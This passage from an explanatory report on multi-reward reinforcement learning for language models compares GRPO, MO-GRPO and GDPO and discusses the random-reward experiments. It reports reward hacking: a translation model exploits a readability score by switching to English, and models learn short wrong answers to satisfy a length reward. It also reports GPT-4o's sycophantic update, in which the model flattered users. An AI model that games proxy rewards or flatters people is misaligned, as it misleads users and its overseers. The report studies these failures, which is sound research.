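| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Once the penalty closed the loophole, ordinary GRPO did nearly as well as MO-GRPO. Most of the harm in this experiment therefore came from a readability score that rewarded the wrong language, and the unequal spreads gave that score more influence on training. MO-GRPO has the advantage of limiting the harm without anyone having to find the loophole first.

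### A bandit where the variable reward is mostly noise

The researchers also tested a bandit with 50 arms and three rewards. For each arm, the three rewards had the same underlying average but different noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. To make the task harder, the researchers subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or failed to improve the two less noisy rewards, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

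Here the high-variance reward hid a useful signal. If one arm's average is 1 higher than another's, its total is 2.9 higher on average, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 9. In the third reward alone, the difference would be 1 and the noise only 0.1. Normalising each reward first raises the difference in the combined signal from about a third of the noise to more than twice the noise.

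Much of the variation in the translation models' readability scores came from choices the models could control, such as using simpler words or switching to English, so they could learn to raise the score. In the bandit, the learner couldn't control the noise, so it had nothing to gain by pursuing it. The correlation formula doesn't distinguish these cases because it uses only the size of the variation. The policy gradient, as in the earlier bandit calculations, depends on whether the reward varies with what the learner does.

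MO-GRPO succeeded in the bandit because the noisiest reward also had the largest spread, so dividing by the spread reduced the noise. But if a reward has a small spread that is mostly noise, the same division amplifies the noise.

### GDPO and rewards that look the same

A team at NVIDIA proposed nearly the same remedy a few months later. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within its group and add the results, as MO-GRPO does. They then normalise the sums again across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. (The Liu who led this work is not the one who led the work on Dr. GRPO.)

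Their argument starts from lost information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. In one group, the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the second answer earns both rewards, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the advantages −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. With the version used earlier in this report, they would be −1 and +1.)

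GDPO distinguishes the two groups. In the first, only one reward differs, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. In the second, both rewards differ and each contributes 0.71, which gives −1.41 and +1.41. Liu and colleagues argue that an answer that earns both rewards should be reinforced more strongly.

They also claim that GDPO can distinguish answers with the same total, but their example doesn't show this. In it, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's advantages are also all zero, contrary to their claim, because the first reward gives +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 and the second gives −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15, which cancel exactly. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to a constant. With three or more rewards, or unequal weights, GDPO can distinguish answers whose totals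 tie.

Their first experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
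| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO's lead over GRPO is modest, and it was even smaller in a model with 3 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues attribute the more surprising result, the 0%, to unstable training, but the unequal ranges of the rewards may also have contributed. If four answers are equally incorrect and only one has the right format, GRPO's division enlarges that difference of 1 to a full-sized advantage. Without the division, the difference stays small compared with the differences in correctness in other groups, so the model may learn little about format.

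In a programming experiment with three rewards, GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests. GDPO's programs had fewer bugs, and fewer of its answers were too long.

### Later tests of separate normalisation

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison in *Two is better than one*. They trained models on mathematics without an answer key, using one reward for how many of a model's sampled answers agreed and another for how confident the model was in the words it generated. They changed only whether they normalised the rewards before or after adding them. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems peaked at 73.0% when they normalised first and 69.4% when they added first. Adding first gave the confidence reward roughly ten times as much influence on the update as the agreement reward.

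Each version was run only once, so some of the 3.6-point difference could be chance. Normalising the proxy rewards separately also didn't make them safe. Without an additional penalty to preserve variety, the GSM8K score of a model trained on both normalised rewards fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. Even when the two rewards are balanced, a model can be confident and consistent while being wrong.

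Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *BalCapRLa*. They trained a model at Apple to describe images, using separate rewards for correctness, coverage of important details and clear language. On three tests of caption quality, the model scored 43.3, 70.0 and −34.0 before training, and 52.0, 75.0 and −12.0 after training with separate normalisation. With summed rewards, it fell to 38.0, 67.0 and −71.8, worse than before training on every test. They suggest that summing the rewards hid useful differences between captions, but they don't report the spread of each reward, so we can't check whether one of them dominated.

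The benefit was smaller in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026), where models answered questions about images. GDPO was about 2 points more accurate than GRPO on average, and more accurate in all but one of the settings compared. Chen and colleagues leave to future work whether separate normalisation caused the improvement.

These results suggest that normalising rewards separately often helps, sometimes a great deal. But the researchers mostly chose rewards they wanted to count about equally, which is the situation the method suits best.

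### When equal influence is the wrong goal

A designer may care much more about one reward than another. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when one reward measures safety and another measures style, or when one scoring model is less reliable. They suggest multiplying each normalised reward by a weight, but they don't test this.

Another of their experiments shows that giving rewards equal influence can have a drawback. They trained models to follow instructions, using a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a second reward for staying close to a reference length. With GRPO, Qwen's score from the reward model rose from 5.55 to 5.81, while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider it best to stay close to the starting model when two important rewards conflict, which may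 be reasonable, but a designer could get the same result without training the model.

The more serious difficulty is that a designer can make the spread small on purpose. Suppose a designer wants correct answers above all and adds a tiny bonus for brevity to break ties. A model writes four answers, and the only wrong one is also the shortest.

| Answer | Correctness | Length bonus | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
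| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, longest | 1 | 0 | +0.55 | −0.76 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.01 | +0.58 | +0.13 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.02 | +0.60 | +1.02 |
| Wrong, shortest | 0 | 0.03 | −1.73 | −0.39 |

Ordinary GRPO works as the designer intended here, favouring all three correct answers almost equally. Normalising each score first gives the length bonus as much influence as correctness, so the longest correct answer gets a lower advantage than the wrong one.

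The designer can fix this by applying a weight after normalisation. If the normalised length bonus is multiplied by 0.1, the four advantages become +0.44, +0.53, +0.62 and −1.60. Separate normalisation can therefore work with unequal priorities, but the designer has to set them with weights, because normalisation removes any priorities built into the original scales.

### When every answer is correct

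Ordinary GRPO has a similar problem once the model gets everything right. Suppose all four answers are correct and have the same bonuses as before.

| Correctness | Length bonus | Total | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 | +1.34 | +1.34 |

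Correctness is the same for every answer, so the advantage depends only on length. The length bonus is at most 3% of the reward for a correct answer, but the update is as large as one based on correctness. This is the near tie described in the previous section, but here the cause is known. Normalising the two scores separately makes no difference, because only the length score varies.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't help either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the change of scale. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so it would keep the advantages between −0.015 and +0.015.

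A weight of 0.1 applied after normalisation would reduce the length advantages to between −0.13 and +0.13. GDPO's last step, however, divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The length advantages stay relatively small as long as other prompts produce both right and wrong answers, but if every answer in the batch is correct, the division restores them to full size.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calculates this enlargement for a single reward. When the reward varies within only some groups, GDPO's final step multiplies those groups' advantages by the square root of the ratio of total groups to varying groups. With 10 varying groups out of 100, the advantages become 3.2 times as large. The paper proposes changing the weights as the model masters each objective, so that training concentrates on the remaining ones. This makes sense if the designer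 really wants the remaining objective, but if it is a rough proxy, the model will pursue it harder when nothing else is guiding the update.

Another variant, *CorrGRPO* (2026), adjusts for correlations between rewards. When applied to GDPO's final step, it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so it changes the size of the update but not the balance between correctness and length.

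Whether this is harmful depends on the bonus. If two answers are equally good, preferring the shorter one saves time and money. But a model that learns to be brief on easy problems may also be brief on hard ones, where it needs more steps to find the answer.

### A length reward that reduced accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested a length reward on competition mathematics. A model received 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens. The team trained three models for 500 steps and tested them on AIME 2024, with 16 attempts at each problem.

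| Model | Accuracy before | With GRPO | With GDPO | Too long before | With GRPO | With GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made the responses much shorter but reduced accuracy for all three models. With GDPO, the models lost less accuracy and exceeded the length limit less often. On four other mathematics tests, the smallest model was more accurate with GDPO on all four, but each of the other two models was slightly more accurate with GRPO on two of them.

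The training curves for the smallest model show that it learned the length limit first. It earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped during the same period. The total reward encourages this because a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both earn 1 point. On a hard problem, stopping early may be the easier way to earn that point.

GDPO gives more credit to the rarer kind of success. Suppose a model writes one long correct answer, two short wrong ones and one long wrong one. The first three have the same total reward, so GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +0.58. Before its final batch step, GDPO gives +0.73 to the correct answer and +0.42 to each short wrong answer. The short wrong answers still become more likely, which may be why GDPO reduced the damage without preventing it.

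With the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses were too long. On AIME, the model clearly relaxed the limit only at a weight of 0.25.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. A short correct answer then receives 2 points, a long correct answer receives 1, and a wrong answer receives none. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% on AIME with GRPO and 57.7% with GDPO, compared with 55.4% before training. The length limit was exceeded by 29.2% of responses with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO, which is more than under the original reward but still far fewer than before training.

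This rule removes the incentive to give short, wrong answers, but it doesn't fix the problem in the last table. When all the answers in a group are correct, they all qualify for the length reward, so any difference in length still determines the whole advantage. Liu and colleagues didn't analyse these all-correct groups separately, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the lost accuracy.

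Ye and colleagues found that a model can also learn to write too little even when nothing rewards brevity. Their length rule gave the language reward only to captions between half and twice the length of a reference caption. Without the rule, training made captions 38% shorter, possibly because a model that says less makes fewer mistakes. With the rule, training made captions 55% longer, and they scored higher on all three tests.

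### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become overly agreeable, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its training combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Among other changes, the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI said can favour more agreeable answers. Each change had seemed beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

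The account supports the claim that added reward signals can weaken an existing one. It doesn't report the signals' variances, weights or correlations, so we can't tell whether unequal variances were the cause.

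## Random rewards that improved mathematics scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model's score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points. This result appears to conflict with the translation and length experiments, in which the models learned from whichever part of the reward varied with their answers. If that is how models learn, a random reward with no connection to the answers should teach them nothing.

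### Five ways to score an answer

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 that specialises in mathematics. They used GRPO with 16 answers per problem and changed only the rule for scoring answers. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory, of which it solved 49.4% before training. The table gives the gain after 300 steps.

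| Reward | An answer scores 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | It matches the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A simulated coin lands on heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The gains for correct and random rewards are the same in the revised version of February 2026. The other three gains come from the first version, of June 2025.

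Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding incorrect answers still reinforced mostly sound reasoning, because many of those answers were close to correct. The model also had to state a readable final answer to earn the reward. A random reward carries no information about the reasoning or the answer's format, so the improvement it produced is the hardest to explain.

On AIME 2024, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised them by 15.3. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed scores on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points, but it has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so most of that range could be chance.

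Other models gained much less. Two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. The Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which improved with every other reward, did not clearly improve with random rewards.

### Why a random reward is not a constant one

A constant reward makes every advantage zero, but random scores usually divide a group into winners and losers. With four answers and a fair coin, these are the possibilities:

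| Answers that score 1 | Chance | Advantage of each winner | Advantage of each loser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 4 | 12.5% | No update | No update |
| 1 | 25% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 37.5% | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 25% | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The advantages average 0.81 in absolute value, so the updates are about as large as they would be with real scores. But every answer is equally likely to score 1. If exactly one answer does, each answer has a one in four chance of an advantage of +1.73 and a three in four chance of −0.58, which average to zero. The other rows also average to zero, so the plain policy gradient is zero on average, as it was for the bandit with random rewards of 0 or 2.

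Shao and colleagues point out that when rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the unrewarded answers are correct too. Training then discourages correct answers as much as it encourages them, so the high share of correct answers among those rewarded can't explain why random rewards help.

They also varied the chance of a random reward. When it was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or even 0.001, accuracy on MATH-500 eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. When it was 0, every answer scored 0 and the model didn't change.

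The result for a reward probability of 0.001 is striking because only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a rewarded response, or about one problem in each batch of 64. More than a third of batches contain none. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a lone rewarded response an advantage of +3.87, so the few updates that occur are large.

### How clipping can turn noise into a direction

Random rewards can't give the updates a consistent direction, so Shao and colleagues looked for one in the training algorithm. They attribute it to the clipping rule, which limits how far training can move a token's probability from what it was when the model wrote the answer.

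In their set-up, the model writes 1,024 answers, and the program then makes eight updates, each using 128 of those answers. By the second update, the model has changed a little, so the program divides each token's current probability by its original one. The clipping rule checks whether this ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2.

| Current probability ÷ original | Update if the answer won | Update if the answer lost | Average with random rewards |
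| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

Inside the range, updates from wins and losses average to zero. Outside it, the rule blocks updates that would move the token further away but allows those that would bring it back, so the average update pushes the token towards the range.

Clipping favours tokens that were already likely, because its limits are percentages of each token's original probability. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore push this token up after a large fall, but never down after a rise. The same holds for any token that started above about 0.83. A token that started at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and can easily cross either.

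We can extend this example by calculating how far a token's logit must move to reach each limit, if the other logits stay fixed.

| Original probability | Limits | Logit change to reach the upper limit | Logit change to reach the lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 0.68 and 1.02 | Impossible | −0.98 |
| 0.65 | 0.52 and 0.78 | +0.65 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 and 0.024 | +0.19 | −0.23 |

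If random updates move logits up and down equally often, common tokens tend to reach the lower limit first and get pushed up, while rare tokens tend to reach the upper limit first and get pushed down. The model gradually puts more probability on tokens that were already likely. The differences are small, though, so the effect would need many updates to matter.

### Code that the model never ran

Strengthening a model's preferences improves its score only if those preferences are good. Before training on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output. In one answer, it predicted the distance between two points to 15 decimal places, then gave the correct exact form, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning and suspect that the model saw many such solutions in its original training data.

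Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. (One table in the first version gives 35% for answers without code, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Under random rewards, the share of answers with code gradually rose to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59%, which accounts for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain.

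The researchers also changed the amount of code directly. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained Qwen model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. This is good evidence that code helps this Qwen model but not models in general. One of the OLMo models wrote code in 98% of its answers but did better without it, so strengthening that habit could not have helped.

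Code is only part of the explanation. When the researchers rewarded incorrect answers only if they contained no Python, the Qwen model improved on MATH-500 as much as before. The model also tended to repeat itself, and rewarding answers without repetition raised its score too. Random rewards may have strengthened several useful behaviors at once.

### Training without clipping

If clipping supplies the direction, removing it should remove the gain. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted the clipping rule from the program. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that the program made only one update per set of answers. The model being updated was then always the same as the one that wrote the answers, so the rule had nothing to clip.

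With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy, the share of answers with code, and the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. Without clipping, that probability stayed about level and accuracy did not reliably improve.

The experiments leave some doubt about whether the gain depends on clipping. The runs with altered batch sizes made an eighth as many updates, which alone might explain why they changed less. The runs without clipping made the full number of updates, but their results varied wildly between random seeds, and some reached high accuracy. A random walk can produce such results, since a model that drifts towards writing code by chance will score better. Clipping seems to make the gain more dependable, but the model can sometimes improve without it.

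In June 2025, the researchers presented clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. The revised version presents clipping as the explanation. *Spurious Rewards*, as published at ICML in 2026, adds that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

### A low starting score

Some critics questioned how the gains were measured before asking what caused them. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add. *Spurious Rewards* is first on their list of papers with weak baseline measurements.

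Shao and colleagues' own tests show how much the starting score depends on the prompt. They gave the untrained model several prompts:

| Prompt | Score on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4% |
| The words "Math Problem:" | 55.8% |
| Instructions from two other research projects | 61.6% and 63.2% |
| Meaningless placeholder text in Latin | 68.8% |

The Latin text, which the team also describes in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, compared with 21.4 points from random rewards. The researchers picked this text at random and note that other randomly picked prompts did not always help. Even so, the untrained model seems to have been capable of most of the improvement that random rewards produced.

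Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced part of the problem to Qwen's chat template, the fixed layout that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. The base model had not trained on this layout, and its score fell sharply when the researchers used it. When they repeated the random-reward experiment, they also found a large gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and none in Llama. But training mostly just raised Qwen to the score that the untrained model had achieved without the template.

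### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues also suspected contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. To check, they showed models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20% | 0% |
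| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only that first part. It could hardly have done this unless it had seen the problems before. This fits the earlier results, in which random rewards helped on AIME 2024 but did little on AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, so that no model could have seen the test before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of each length and tested it on another 300. Correct answers often had many decimal places, so the reward for correctness gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily, and its average score eventually exceeded the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and any gains were marginal, especially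 on the longer expressions. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorised answers. They accept that clipping favours common tokens, but argue that on MATH-500 those tokens make up memorised solutions. In the arithmetic test, a typical token had a probability near 0.5, and they say random updates rarely move such a token outside its clipping limits. By the calculation above, it would leave them more easily than a token at 0.85. A better reason for the lack of improvement is that the limits are equally far above and below the token's probability, so the upward and downward pushes cancel.

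The contamination is well established, but the arithmetic test doesn't prove that memory caused the gain. Besides being new, long calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in leaving little choice of method, so a model that already knows a good strategy for word problems may have nothing useful to strengthen. Shao and colleagues also found that the Qwen model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is hard to do by recalling an answer. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories, so it may have memorised types of solution as well as particular ones.

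*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that random or incorrect rewards act through particular layers of the network to switch the model from reasoning to memorised shortcuts. For these tests, it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But that would include any problem the model solved by switching to code, so the criterion partly assumes the conclusion.

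On the tests the models can't have memorised, correct rewards still improve scores, but random rewards give little or no reliable improvement. This matches the zero average in the four-answer table.

### The later dispute over clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accept that random rewards can raise scores but deny that clipping's bias is a useful learning signal. They calculate an upper bound on the average correction that clipping makes to an update, and the bound shrinks as the step size does. The bound alone doesn't rule out a useful signal, because small corrections in a consistent direction can add up over hundreds of steps.

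They argue that clipping instead lowers the model's entropy, so its answers become more predictable. Entropy did fall in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A standard approximation that leaves out clipping predicts no change, because under it an update lowers entropy when likely answers get higher advantages than unlikely ones, and random rewards don't favour either kind.

Lowering a model's entropy makes its answers more predictable, which can raise or lower its accuracy. One simple way to lower entropy is to square the model's probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40%, the right answer rises to 69%. If the right answer starts at 30% and two wrong ones at 50% and 20%, the right answer falls to 24%. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that lower entropy isn't enough to improve performance.

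*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the effects of the two clipping limits. The upper limit makes the model more predictable, and the lower limit makes it more varied. The paper describes falling entropy as the consistent driver of training with random rewards across many model families. This gives entropy a larger role than it has in Chen and colleagues' account, but both papers hold that clipping works by changing how varied the answers are. Shao and colleagues' account is close to this despite the disagreement, since a model that puts more probability on its preferred answers also has lower entropy.

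The disagreement about other models is harder to resolve. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, and conclude that contamination can't fully explain the gains. Shao's and Wu's groups found no such benefit in the Llama models they tested. The difference may come partly from the choice of models, since Chen and colleagues included distilled models, which had trained on other models' answers. Chen and colleagues also relied mainly on MATH-500, so their results don't show that random rewards help on new problems. They cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

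Whatever the mechanism, random rewards are a useful control for researchers. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods that train with little or no outside feedback. Both did well on Qwen models but often failed on others. One of them, which trains on a single problem, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26 points, compared with 21.4 points for random rewards.
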